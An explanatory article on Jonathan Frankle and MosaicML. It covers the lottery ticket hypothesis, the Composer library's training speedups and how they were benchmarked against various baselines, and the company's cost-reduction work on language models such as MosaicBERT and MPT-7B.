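# Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML and the effort to make AI training cheaper

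## How MosaicML was founded and what Frankle did there

MosaicML was a San Francisco startup that developed software for training neural networks, the type of program behind image recognition and chatbots. Its founders wanted to make training cheaper by changing the procedure instead of the hardware. MosaicML launched publicly in October 2021, and the data-management company Databricks bought it in 2023. Jonathan Frankle led MosaicML's research as chief scientist. He was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the company started.

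### What a training run costs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are worthless at first. To train the network, a program feeds it some examples and measures how far its answers are from the right ones. The program then works out which direction to move each weight to shrink the error, typically using a method called backpropagation, and moves each weight a little that way. It repeats these steps with more examples many thousands of times. The whole process, from random weights to finished model, is called a training run.

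Companies do this arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and they often rent the chips by the hour from a cloud provider. The bill is the number of chips times the hours times the hourly price. Eight chips for ten hours at, say, $3 an hour cost $240, which a student might be able to afford. Training a large language model can take thousands of chips for months. Outsiders could only estimate what the biggest runs cost. In AIwire's *MosaicML Comes Out of Stealth Aiming to Make Machine Learning Training Cheaper*, Naveen Rao, MosaicML's chief executive, put a single run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $5 million. A Forbes article quoted by steve.blog (2021) gave a figure of nearly $12 million for the same model.

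Training can be made cheaper by doing the same arithmetic on better chips or with better-written code, or by doing different arithmetic. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey whose third author worked at MosaicML, describes the second approach as changing "the semantics of the training program". This carries a risk that faster chips do not, because a different procedure produces a different network, which may be worse. Stopping training halfway, for example, halves the time but can produce a worse network.

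So a speedup only counts at equal quality. Suppose the ordinary procedure, the baseline, takes ten hours to reach 76% accuracy on pictures the network has not seen before. If a new procedure reaches 76% in four hours, the speedup is 10/4, or 2.5, and the bill for the same rented chips falls by 60%.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle's research at MIT had started with a different kind of waste, the unneeded weights in neural networks. Engineers had long known that they could delete most of a trained network's weights, often more than 90%, without hurting its accuracy. This technique, called pruning, reduces the computation needed to run the network but not to train it, because the weights are deleted after training. When people tried to reduce training computation by using small networks from the start, those networks learned badly.

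In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and his doctoral adviser, MIT professor Michael Carbin, found out what had been going wrong. They gave a network random starting weights, trained it, and pruned the weights that had ended up closest to zero. Their new step was to reset every surviving weight to its random starting value before training the smaller network again. This time it learned well. They compared the subnetwork to a lottery winner because its connections happened to draw starting values from which it could learn.

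The full network starts with weights θ₀ and reaches its lowest error on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. A mask m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. The hypothesis is that, for some mask that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, the subnetwork starting from m ⊙ θ₀ (the kept weights at their starting values, the rest at zero) reaches its own lowest held-out error at a step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

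The evidence came from small networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error 38% earlier than the full network. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave the weights new random starting values. The original subnetwork learned 2.51 times faster than this version and was half a percentage point more accurate, so its connections alone could not fully explain its performance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the best subnetworks of three larger designs reached their lowest error 2.5 to 3.5 times sooner than the full networks. The paper won a best paper award in 2019 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

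None of this made training cheaper, because finding the winning subnetwork requires training the full network first. The best results came from pruning in rounds, removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time. Getting down to 21% of the weights takes seven rounds (0.8 to the seventh power is about 0.21), which means seven training runs before the quick eighth one can begin. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning everything at once, which worked, but less well. They could only hope that someone might learn to identify the winning weights early, which would make training cheaper.

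Hardware was also a problem, because the surviving weights are scattered irregularly through the network and ordinary chips are not built to skip the zeros between them. A network that is 79% zeros therefore takes about as long to run as a full one. In *Jonathan Frankle*, a Gradient Dissent podcast episode recorded in spring 2023, Frankle said that on cost the work was "a bit of a swing and a miss". *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

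### From an email to a launch

Rao was looking for a new problem in 2020. He had co-founded Nervana Systems, an early AI chip maker, in 2014, sold it to Intel two years later, and run Intel's AI division until early 2020. By then, he recalled in Orrick's *Episode 8*, Nvidia had largely won the hardware contest, and he was confident that chips would keep improving without him. He saw an opening in software and algorithms, and thought better ones could cut the cost of training a large model from millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

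That year he emailed Frankle and Carbin out of the blue and proposed starting a company. According to MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, he had read one of their papers on shrinking networks without losing performance, which fits the lottery ticket work. Hanlin Tang, who had led software development at Nervana and followed Rao to Intel, joined them.

Frankle wanted to save money on training. His pruning method didn't do that, but it probably appealed to him because it implied that ordinary training was far more expensive than necessary, since a network could learn as well with a fifth of its weights. Frankle has drawn much the same connection. He told Gradient Dissent that people train a network in a particular way mostly because somebody else did it that way and got it to work. He described MosaicML as a second attempt at the same question, this time without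 the pruned networks and using anything that saves money on real hardware. Press accounts sometimes missed this change of plan. Knight, writing in WIRED, presented pruning as the startup's method.

Sources date MosaicML's start to late 2020 or 2021. AIwire says it was incorporated on 1 December 2020, while Rao, in Unusual Ventures' *MosaicML's product-market fit journey* (2023), speaks of starting in January 2021. The founders first considered a more radical idea, moving away from backpropagation, but found it impractical. They then turned to the many published tricks for faster training, which few people had tried together. MIT EECS reports that combining several of them let the founders train an image classifier four times faster than before. Tang kept telling Frankle that a startup is a series of hypotheses to test. Frankle says in Madrona's *AI+Data in the Enterprise* that this gave him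 a way to make progress when things were hard, which they were "for a long time".

The company announced its plans on 13 October 2021. It had raised $37 million from Lux Capital, DCVC, Future Ventures, Playground Global and others. It released Composer, a free library of speedup methods, and Explorer, a tool that charted the trade-offs between cost, time and quality. It had no sales yet. Rao meant to sell first to businesses outside the technology industry, since Google and Facebook had the staff and money to manage on their own. The Next Platform liked the tools but said it "remains to be seen" how they would turn into a thriving business. By May 2023 the company had raised $64 million in total, according to Reuters' *MosaicML launches new service in bid to challenge OpenAI on price* (2023).

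The name MosaicML refers to the founders' plan to combine many techniques, since they had found no single one that made training cheap. In *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a Latent Space podcast interview from May 2023, Frankle gave the name a second meaning, saying that the company made its money by putting all the pieces together for customers and had no single secret trick to protect.

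### The argument for changing the algorithm

Frankle set out the company's reasoning in an invited workshop talk, *Faster Neural Network Training, Algorithmically*. Training costs were doubling every few months while improvements in hardware stagnated, so people without immense budgets could not simply wait for better chips. The remaining option was to change the training algorithm. Machine learning is approximate, so it allows shortcuts that most software does not. A payroll program that takes a shortcut and prints different totals is broken, but a shortcut in training that leads to different weights is acceptable if the network recognizes pictures as well as the baseline does. Frankle therefore considered such changes fine "so long as we properly account for the consequences".

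Few people disputed that costs were rising. David Kanter, who runs MLCommons, an industry group that measures the speed of AI chips, told WIRED at the time of the launch that the cost of training was "absolutely going up". The claim about hardware is weaker. Abhinav Venigalla, one of Frankle's researchers, said in the Latent Space interview that Nvidia's next chip, the H100, should by itself be at least twice as fast as the one before, and that a more compact number format might double the speed again. The case for better algorithms can therefore no longer depend on chips failing to improve, but it still holds because the gains from algorithms and chips can multiply.

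Most of the difficulty is in checking the condition about quality. An image classifier is easy to check by counting its correct answers. Free-form text from a language model can't be scored that way, and Frankle said in the same interview that nobody knew how to evaluate it properly. The claim of "equal quality" is therefore better supported for the company's image models than for its language models.

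At its launch, MosaicML said its mission was to reduce "the time, cost, energy, and carbon impact" of training. Its *About Us* page also said that large-scale machine learning should be available to everyone, "not just large companies". Choi (2022), then the company's chief growth officer, told an MIT audience that the best models should not belong to only five companies, and that ordinary corporations could not pay $15 million per training run.

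Rao made the same point in business terms. If a model costs $10 million to train and the service built on it earns a 30% margin, the service needs more than $30 million in revenue to recover the training cost. If training costs $1 million, it needs only a little over $3 million, so many more uses become worth trying. He compared this with the personal computer, which turned programming from something only a few researchers did into something a child could learn at home.

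Some of these aims can conflict, though. A faster run uses less energy, but if cheap training attracts many new users, as Rao hoped, total energy use can rise even as each run uses less. Widening access requires that growth, which weakens the argument that cheaper training reduces carbon emissions.

Frankle wanted cheaper training partly for personal reasons. His lab at MIT did not work on machine learning and had no GPUs, unlike his friends' labs. He told Latent Space that he began the lottery ticket experiments on his laptop, that he had to beg for a single GPU, and that at heart he was still the second-year student who envied his friends. He also thought science depended on cheap training, because researchers need more than one run to learn how networks behave, just as biologists test a drug on more than one cell. His own doctoral work left him with more than a million saved models, which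 he deleted when he cleared out his files.

Investor Steve Jurvetson of Future Ventures, who had also led the first investment in Nervana, wrote on steve.blog when MosaicML launched that its methods had already improved the price-performance of training fourfold. He expected "Mosaic's Law" to hold for the near future, with learning per dollar quadrupling every year. At that rate, training would be 64 times cheaper after three years.

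Jurvetson offered some history in support. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had halved every 16 months since 2012. That was a 44-fold saving, compared with 11-fold over the same period from Moore's Law, the steady improvement of chips. These figures show algorithms improving faster than hardware, but they also make his forecast look steep. Algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, which multiply to roughly 2.4-fold, well short of the fourfold gain he predicted. Jurvetson, who owned part of MosaicML, had extrapolated Mosaic's Law from one early result by the company.

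### Frankle's title and his work

Accounts differ on whether Frankle was a founder. MosaicML's own website listed Rao and Tang as co-founders, Carbin as founding advisor and Frankle as chief scientist. The investor DCVC also named Rao and Tang among the cofounders and called Carbin a key advisor. MIT EECS and MIT CSAIL's *Jonathan Frankle PhD ‘23 earns AAAI/ACM SIGAI Doctoral Dissertation Award* calls both Frankle and Carbin co-founders, and Madrona also calls Frankle one. His Databricks speaker biography describes him as "on the founding team", wording that fits every account and that a photo caption in Reuters' *Ex-Intel executives' startup aims to tackle spiraling costs of AI* (2021) used for all four men. The first version of the Reuters story, by Nellis (2021), published on launch day, wrongly called Carbin a doctoral student, and Reuters issued a correction.

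Frankle led MosaicML's research team, which had about 15 people by May 2023. Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference where he spoke, describes the team's work as studying how practical networks learn, developing changes to the training algorithm that make it more efficient, and combining those changes into recipes. Combining them was the hard part, because speedup methods interfere with one another and a gain on one model may vanish on the next. Frankle said on the Gradient Dissent podcast that the work was artisanal and that he did not expect to automate it soon. The researchers had to get to know each method the way he had got to know lottery tickets over five years. Lottery tickets were now one of the dozens of interventions they tried.

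Frankle ran the team as part of a business. It did not submit papers to conferences, and he advised anyone who wanted to do open-ended research to work elsewhere. But the team published its methods in blog posts and in Composer, partly because customers were unlikely to trust a company that changed their models in secret ways. The company made its money from its paid platform for running large jobs. Frankle told Latent Space that his own dissertation sat 99% finished for two years. He didn't defend it until 2023, when he had already arranged a faculty post at Harvard.

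*MosaicML Acquisition* (2023), a notice from Harvard's Kempner Institute, with which Frankle was affiliated, says that the technology behind the platform took shape under his leadership. Frankle was more modest in his workshop talk, where he wrote "I'm simply the messenger" and described the results as the collective work of a dozen researchers.

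## How Composer speeds up training, and what it achieved on image models

Composer, MosaicML's library of speedup methods, is an add-on to PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. It contains more than two dozen methods, most of them from other people's papers, and a training program that can apply several of them at once. MosaicML documented its results most fully for ResNets, image classifiers introduced in 2015 that were still a standard test case in 2022.

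### Inside the training loop

Each step of a training run handles one batch of examples, perhaps a thousand pictures. In the forward pass, the network produces its answers, and the loss measures their error. The backward pass is backpropagation, and the optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights. An epoch covers all the training examples once, and a common length for a run on ImageNet is 90 epochs.

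Most speedup methods change something in the middle of this loop. A researcher can add one by editing the loop's code, but after five or six edits the changes start to interfere with each other. Composer's training program has fixed points in the loop, which MosaicML calls events, where methods can make their changes. MosaicML's *Algorithms*, a page of the library's documentation, lists one event after the program builds the network, one after a batch arrives, and others before and after the forward pass, the loss calculation and the backward pass.

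Each method has a "match" function, which checks whether the method should run at the current event, and an "apply" function, which makes the change. "Apply" does this by editing the state, a shared record that holds the network, the current batch, the optimizer and other details of the run. A callback is a function that runs at a set point in a program. Many callbacks only read the state, for example to record the loss. Composer's can also edit it, so MosaicML calls them two-way callbacks, an idea it credits to a 2020 paper by Howard and colleagues.

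This gives a method access to every part of the run. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, so it changes the data and the loss. BlurPool changes the network's layers. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes how the optimizer computes each update, and layer freezing changes the schedule so that training gradually stops updating parts of the network.

Composer also controls the order in which methods run. If a user lists methods A, B and C, they run in that order at a "before" event and in reverse at the matching "after" event. A method can therefore change the labels just before the loss calculation and restore them just after, without interfering with the other methods.

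### Two ways to save time

Bartoldson and colleagues write the total time of a training run as the sum of the times of its n steps:

T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

A method can save time by making the steps cheaper or by reducing the number of steps.

Progressive resizing reduces the computation per step by starting the run with small versions of the pictures and enlarging them as training goes on. A 112×112 picture has a quarter as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so a ResNet needs about a quarter of the arithmetic to process it. The network can learn rough shapes from the small pictures and then fine detail from the large ones.

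The channels-last memory format also makes training steps faster, by changing the order in which the computer stores a picture's values. A color picture has three values at each position (red, green and blue), and deeper in the network each position has hundreds. PyTorch normally stores the first value for every position, then the second value for every position, and so on. Channels-last stores all the values for one position together, which suits the way recent GPUs do the network's arithmetic.

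Channels-last doesn't change the arithmetic, so it is a better implementation rather than a new algorithm, but it accounts for a good part of MosaicML's gains. MosaicML's *A PyTorch Library for Efficient Neural Network Training*, the library's 2022 README, lists a 1.5x speedup from channels-last on ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. No other method in the ResNet-101 recipe has a higher figure.

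Other methods raise accuracy. If one takes the network above the target accuracy, the user can shorten the run until accuracy falls back to the target, as MosaicML researcher Davis Blalock explained in his newsletter issue *7x Faster ResNet-50, BIG-Bench, Neural corpus indexer, DeepSpeed & fp8 quantization* (dblalock, 2022). The user also has to compress the learning rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The moves usually start large and shrink toward the end, so a run that stops early misses the small final adjustments.

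Label smoothing raises accuracy by making the target answers less absolute. ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Normally the right one has a target of 1 and the rest have 0, which pushes the network toward complete certainty. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the target and spreads it evenly over all K categories:

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α/K

With α = 0.1, the right category's target becomes 0.9001 and each of the others becomes 0.0001. This is a form of regularization, a set of techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training examples.

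BlurPool fixes a flaw in how image networks shrink pictures. The network repeatedly discards some of the values as a picture passes through its layers, for example by keeping only every second one. Fine patterns can then turn into false coarse ones, much as a striped shirt shimmers on television. BlurPool prevents most of this by slightly blurring the values before each reduction. The blurring takes some extra computation, but on ResNet-101 the gain in accuracy more than made up for it, and MosaicML lists a speedup of 1.2.

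### The composition problem

Suppose one method makes each step 1.5 times cheaper and another cuts the number of steps by the same factor. Together they should make training 2.25 times faster, because they save different things. In practice the gains are usually smaller. MosaicML's 2022 recipe for ResNet-101 combined BlurPool (1.2), channels-last (1.5), label smoothing (1.5), MixUp (1.5), progressive resizing (1.3) and SAM (1.5). If the gains had multiplied, the result would have been

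1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 7.9

The measured speedup was 3.5. A ten-hour run would therefore take almost three hours instead of an hour and a quarter.

The README's second example combines two methods for training the language model GPT-2. One changes how the model keeps track of word order and is listed with a speedup of 1.6, and the other starts training on short passages and is listed at 1.5. The product is 2.4, but together they gave 1.7. Another table in the same README lists the two speedups as only 1.5 and 1.2. By those figures the product is 1.8 and almost nothing is lost, so this example is weaker evidence that methods lose some of their speedup when combined. For ResNet-101, the only such discrepancy is SAM, listed at 1.4 instead of 1.5. Using the lower figure reduces the product to 7.4, which still leaves a large shortfall.

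Gains overlap when two methods fix the same problem. Leavitt gives an example in *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive*, from 30-epoch runs of ResNet-50. MixUp and label smoothing are both forms of regularization, and a network that sees each picture only 30 times has little chance to memorize it. The network reached 75.91% accuracy with both methods, 76.04% with MixUp alone, and either 76.33% (in Leavitt's text) or 76.033% (in a table) with label smoothing alone. These differences are small for averages of as few as three runs. But using both methods was also the slowest option, at about 18,000 pictures a second against 19,100 for label smoothing alone, so there was no reason to combine them.

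Methods can also compete for the same hardware. RandAugment uses the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) to randomly distort training pictures while the GPUs train the network. Leavitt found that one distortion per picture cut the number of pictures processed per second by 18%, and a second cut it by a further 12%. Once the GPUs are waiting for pictures, a method that reduces the GPUs' work saves no time.

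The best combination therefore depends on the machine. Leavitt ran the company's most CPU-intensive recipe on two rented machines with the same type and number of GPUs, and one ran it at 64% of the other's speed. With a less CPU-intensive recipe, the two were almost equally fast.

Whether a method helps can depend on small details. All of MosaicML's ResNet-50 recipes replaced the usual loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question. With PyTorch's default starting values, this change lowered accuracy in a 36-epoch test from 76.29% to 75.91%. When Leavitt's team set the starting values so that each "yes" began with a probability of about one in a thousand, accuracy rose to 76.75%. Composer can run the methods in the right order, but finding out which ones work well together took experiments like these.

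### The ResNet-50 recipes

In 2022 MosaicML released three recipes for training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, called Mild, Medium and Hot. Mild is for runs of up to 60 epochs and accuracies up to 78.1%. It uses the four methods explained above, the new loss, a faster program for loading images, and two other techniques. Medium is for runs of 60 to 240 epochs and adds MixUp and SAM. Hot is for longer runs and reaches 81%. It adds RandAugment and other regularization, including ColOut, MosaicML's own method of deleting random rows and columns of pixels.

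The recipes differ mainly in how much regularization they use. Leavitt, Yuen and Crawford report in *Blazingly Fast Computer Vision Training with the Mosaic ResNet and Composer* that more regularization helps long runs and hurts short ones. Applying SAM at every step roughly halves training speed, so Medium applies it at every tenth step and Hot at every fifth. The results for SAM fit the same pattern. In a 180-epoch run, applying it at every fifth step instead of every tenth took 17 minutes longer and did not improve accuracy. At 450 epochs, it took 41 minutes longer and raised accuracy from 80.69% to 80.78%.

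To choose the methods, the team first found reasonable settings for each one separately. It then trained different sets of methods for 90 epochs and kept the set that matched the baseline's 76.6% accuracy in the least time, which became Medium. The team made Mild and Hot by adding and removing single methods at other run lengths, then tried slightly higher and lower values for some settings. Leavitt presents this light tuning as a strength because users could expect similar results without an exhaustive search.

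In the main result, Mild reached 76.6% in 25.3 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, while the baseline took 180 minutes, a 7.1-times speedup. Both figures are averages over five runs that differ only in their random choices, such as the starting weights, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

One weakness of the study is that MosaicML used the same test pictures to select the recipes and to report their accuracy, after more than 500 training runs. Selecting the best of many attempts this way tends to overstate its accuracy slightly. That could account for a few tenths of a percentage point of accuracy, but hardly for a sevenfold difference in training time.

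### MLPerf and the choice of baseline

MosaicML also entered a version of Mild in MLPerf, the speed contest run by MLCommons. The image task measures how long a system takes to train ResNet-50 to 75.9% accuracy. Shah, Khudia and Tang report in *MosaicML Satisfies the Need for Speed with MLPerf Results* that training took 23.8 minutes with Composer's methods and 110.5 minutes with the company's own baseline. Nvidia's entry took 28.7 minutes on the same hardware.

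MosaicML's 17% advantage over Nvidia comes from comparing results in two divisions with different rules. Nvidia entered the closed division, where entrants must use a prescribed model and training procedure so that the contest compares hardware and code. MosaicML entered the open division, which allows changes to the procedure.

The size of MosaicML's speedup depends heavily on which training recipe it is compared with. The comparisons below all use eight A100 GPUs. The A2 and A3 recipes come from Timm, a popular library of image models, and other researchers had already optimized them. The PyTorch recipe comes from the PyTorch blog.

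| Baseline | Accuracy (baseline / MosaicML) | Baseline time (minutes) | MosaicML time (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, adapted from Nvidia's examples | 76.6% / 76.6% | 180 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| MosaicML's own MLPerf baseline | 75.9% / 75.9% | 110.5 | 23.8 | 4.6 |
| Timm A3 | 78.1% / 78.1% | about 131 | 52.4 | 2.5 |
| Timm A2 | 79.8% / 79.9% | 501 | 255 | 2.0 |
| PyTorch blog recipe | 80.9% / 81.0% | 1,439 | 880 | 1.6 |
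| Nvidia's MLPerf entry | 75.9% / 75.9% | 28.7 | 23.8 | 1.2 |

The times for the timm and PyTorch recipes are estimates. Leavitt's team trained each for ten epochs, scaled the time up to the full run, and took the accuracy from the original publications. The time estimates should be reasonably close, since later epochs in such recipes take about as long as early ones.

Blalock wrote in his newsletter that anyone without a tool like Composer was probably wasting more than 80% of their computation. That is true of someone using the standard settings, for whom Composer would cut training time by 86%. The cut would be 60% for someone already using timm A3, and only 17% for someone using Nvidia's contest code.

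Shah and colleagues responded to the Nvidia comparison by noting that Nvidia had written its entry in MXNet, a framework few practitioners used, and had tuned it for this one benchmark. Such code rarely helps with other tasks. MosaicML's entry was general-purpose PyTorch code, and users could add the same methods to their own models in a few lines.

This is a fair point about convenience, and for most companies in 2022 the realistic alternative was ordinary PyTorch. But a method that is easy to add won't necessarily help on a different model, and the contest tested only ResNet-50. Nvidia also achieved nearly as large a gain through ordinary engineering. Its entry was 3.9 times faster than MosaicML's baseline under rules that limited changes to the algorithm, compared with 4.6 times for Composer's methods. Shah and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, but the gains would probably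 overlap, since some of Composer's came from faster data loading and memory layout, which Nvidia's engineers had likely optimized already.

In Composer's README, MosaicML claims large gains on other image models too. Training time for DeepLab v3, which labels every pixel of a picture, fell from three and a half hours to 39 minutes. MosaicML also claims an eightfold speedup for the image generator Stable Diffusion, although the costs listed beside it fall only fourfold, from $200,000 to $50,000.

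### What a stricter contest found

MLCommons also runs AlgoPerf, a contest that tries to isolate the effect of the training algorithm. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. Entrants may change how the optimizer updates the weights, how the program picks examples for each batch, and the batch size. They may not change the network, add new distortions of the data or use faster low-level code. The same entry has to work on several tasks, including speech recognition, translation and medical imaging, and the organizers time every run on identical hardware.

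The first competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues found in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) that the winner, an optimizer named Distributed Shampoo, cut training time by about 28% compared with a well-tuned baseline across eight tasks, a speedup of about 1.4 times. The speedup was about 2.1 times on one image classifier but only 1.05 times on one of the speech models.

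ResNet-50 was the hardest task. The target was about 77.4% accuracy, while Leavitt says MosaicML's standard baseline could reach at most 76.7%. Only one entry met the target reliably. The overall winner reached it in fewer than three of its five attempts, and the competition's baseline also fell short. The organizers counted both as finishing at the time limit when they calculated the average, so ResNet-50 added nothing to the 28%.

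The two projects' figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Composer's methods are five times as good as the best optimizer. AlgoPerf's rules exclude BlurPool, channels-last and the faster data loading, which together produced much of MosaicML's gain. MosaicML tuned its recipes for one network, while an AlgoPerf entry has to do well on every network in the benchmark. AlgoPerf also used a stronger baseline. The two projects changed different parts of the training loop, since MosaicML's ResNet-50 recipes all kept stochastic gradient descent, the oldest and simplest of the common optimizers. A better optimizer might therefore add to Composer's gains, though the composition problem makes it unlikely that the two speedups would fully multiply.

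Newer results suggest that general-purpose gains are still hard to find. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 entries on nine tasks. Each entry used the same settings for every task, apart from batch size. The winner, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on six tasks, and ResNet-50 was again among the failures. The second-place entry was in effect a well-tuned version of AdamW, an optimizer that was already widely used. In a separate test, the optimizer Muon scored about twice as high when the researchers tuned it for each task as when they used one shared setting. This supports Frankle's view that finding a good recipe has to be done by hand.

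### Composer today

Composer is still free to download, but its purpose has shifted. In 2022 MosaicML presented it as a collection of speedup methods. MosaicML's current README, *Supercharge your Model Training*, describes a framework for training large models on many GPUs, with tools for splitting a model across chips and recovering from failed runs. The speedup methods are now one item in a long list of features. The README includes the line "Gone are the days of AlexNet and ResNet", although it still advertises the sevenfold ResNet-50 result. It now gives the baseline as 3 hours 33 minutes instead of 180 minutes, which would make the speedup about 8.5-fold.

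Development of Composer appears to have stalled. MosaicML (2025) released version 0.32.1 in July 2025, and it was still the latest in October 2026. Before that, the library had averaged a release every two and a half weeks, according to Release Alert's *mosaicml/composer*. The last version requires a PyTorch release older than 2.7.1, so users who want a newer PyTorch have to adapt the library themselves, which its open-source license allows. The repository was still public in October 2025, when Databricks Mosaic Research, the team's current name on GitHub, displayed it first among its projects.

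## How MosaicML cut the cost of language models

In his 2023 workshop talk, Frankle reported that MosaicML had cut training time by a factor of 5 to 7 for standard image models but only 2 to 3 for standard language models. The 1.7-times result on GPT-2 was slightly below that range.

Part of the gap probably comes from the baselines, since the sevenfold speedup on ResNet-50 shrank to 2.5 times or less against recipes that other researchers had already tuned. Regularization methods such as label smoothing and MixUp also help large language models less, because these models go through much of their text only once. Most of the savings on large language models came from choosing a better model size and keeping the chips busy.

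### The $450,000 estimate

In September 2022, Venigalla and Li estimated in *Mosaic LLMs* that training a model of GPT-3 quality cost about $450,000. MosaicML had just polled Twitter and LinkedIn users, and about 60% of respondents had guessed more than $1 million.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are mostly weights. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes about two arithmetic operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so

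computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

MosaicML's plan: 6 × 30 billion × 610 billion = 1.10 × 10²³ operations

MosaicML's plan therefore needed 65% less computation. It had a much smaller model and twice as much text.

The idea came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its researchers had trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token:

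loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other constants come from the fit. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term, and adding text shrinks the last one, both with diminishing returns. If the computation is fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the text. Compute-optimal training balances the two to get the lowest loss, which takes roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat its own 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computation budget.

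Venigalla and Li used the formula to predict a loss of 2.078 for GPT-3's recipe and 2.071 for their own. "GPT-3 quality" meant only that these two predictions were nearly equal. The company was still training the model, and even an equal loss would not guarantee equal results on particular tasks.

GPT-3's original recipe would have cost about $1.3 million at MosaicML's price and speed, 2.87 times as much as the new one. The people who guessed more than $1 million were therefore right about the original recipe. In 2021, Rao had estimated that GPT-3's training run cost $5 million. If he was right, newer chips, lower prices and better software account for the drop from $5 million to $1.3 million, and Chinchilla scaling accounts for the further drop to the new recipe's cost.

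### Keeping the chips busy

The estimate also depended on hardware utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training the model. Venigalla and Li reported more than 40%. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilization the planned training run would take about 244,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, MosaicML's price the following spring, the run would cost about $490,000 at 40% utilization, $450,000 at 43%, and $980,000 at 20%.

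Utilization falls when chips wait for data, which is hard to avoid with large models because they do not fit on one chip. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of memory, while each of MosaicML's A100s had 40 gigabytes. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the chips average their corrections to the weights. MosaicML used a variant from PyTorch called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip stores only a slice of the model. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chips send each other the missing slices, use them and discard them. With FSDP, 32 A100s have enough memory to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

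Megatron-LM, an established alternative, can also split the arithmetic inside the model among the chips. This is fast, but it makes the code hard to modify. According to Venigalla and Li, FSDP's utilization was as good or better, but its main advantage for MosaicML was that customers could change the model without rewriting the code that spread it over the chips.

Chips also break, and because they work in step, one dead chip stops the whole run. Venigalla told Latent Space that a run on 512 GPUs failed about every two days. At first, MosaicML's engineers got up at two in the morning to find the broken machine and restart the job. They gradually automated each step, until a monitoring program stopped the job, tested the machines, removed the broken ones and restarted training from the last saved copy of the model.

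Restarting can be slow too. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, 1,024 GPUs sat idle for about half an hour while the program skipped forward to its place in the data. At $2 per GPU per hour, such a delay costs about $1,000. MosaicML's data software could resume from any point almost immediately.

### MosaicBERT

The 2022 estimate used a plain GPT design with few changes. *MosaicBERT* (Nadeem, Sardana and colleagues, 2023), which Frankle co-wrote, gives the clearest evidence that changes to the network and its training can speed up a language model at equal quality. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that companies use to search and classify text. During training, it fills in words that have been hidden in a passage.

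Some of the changes made the same work faster. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step that relates each word to the others, by reading and writing the chip's slower memory less often. Unpadding removes the filler that makes passages in a batch equally long. The team also used two-byte instead of four-byte numbers in LayerNorm, a step that keeps the network's values in a stable range.

Other changes altered the network or its task. ALiBi replaces BERT's learned markers of word position with a penalty for distance. It subtracts m × d from the attention score of two words d positions apart, where m is a fixed number, so nearby words count for more. Gated linear units increase the model from 110 million parameters to 137 million, which slows each step but raises accuracy. The team also hid 30% of the words instead of 15%, which raised accuracy slightly without slowing training. To limit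 the composition problem, the team chose changes that affect different parts of the network.

On eight A100 GPUs, standard BERT took 11.5 hours to reach an average score of 83.2 on GLUE, a set of language tests. MosaicBERT took about 4.6 hours. These rounded times give a speedup of 2.5, although the paper gives 2.38. The comparison is fair because the baseline had the same training text, fast data loading and compact number format. Both results are averages over five runs.

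The paper's best-known result is a MosaicBERT model that scored 79.6 after 1.13 hours of training, at a cost of about $20. The original BERT had scored slightly higher, at 81.0. MosaicBERT passed that score after 2.81 hours, reaching 82.2 for about $50.

The gain was smaller on a larger model. BERT-Large needed 23.35 hours of training to score 83.2, and MosaicBERT-Large got there in 15.85, a 1.47-fold speedup. The team had developed its changes on the smaller model and then applied them to the larger one, so changes tuned for the larger model might have done better.

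### MPT-7B

Several of these changes went into MPT-7B, a text-generating model that MosaicML released in May 2023. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* says that MosaicML trained it on one trillion tokens in 9.5 days, using 440 A100s. Four hardware failures interrupted the run, about as many as Venigalla's failure rate predicts for that many chips and days. The platform recovered from each one without human help.

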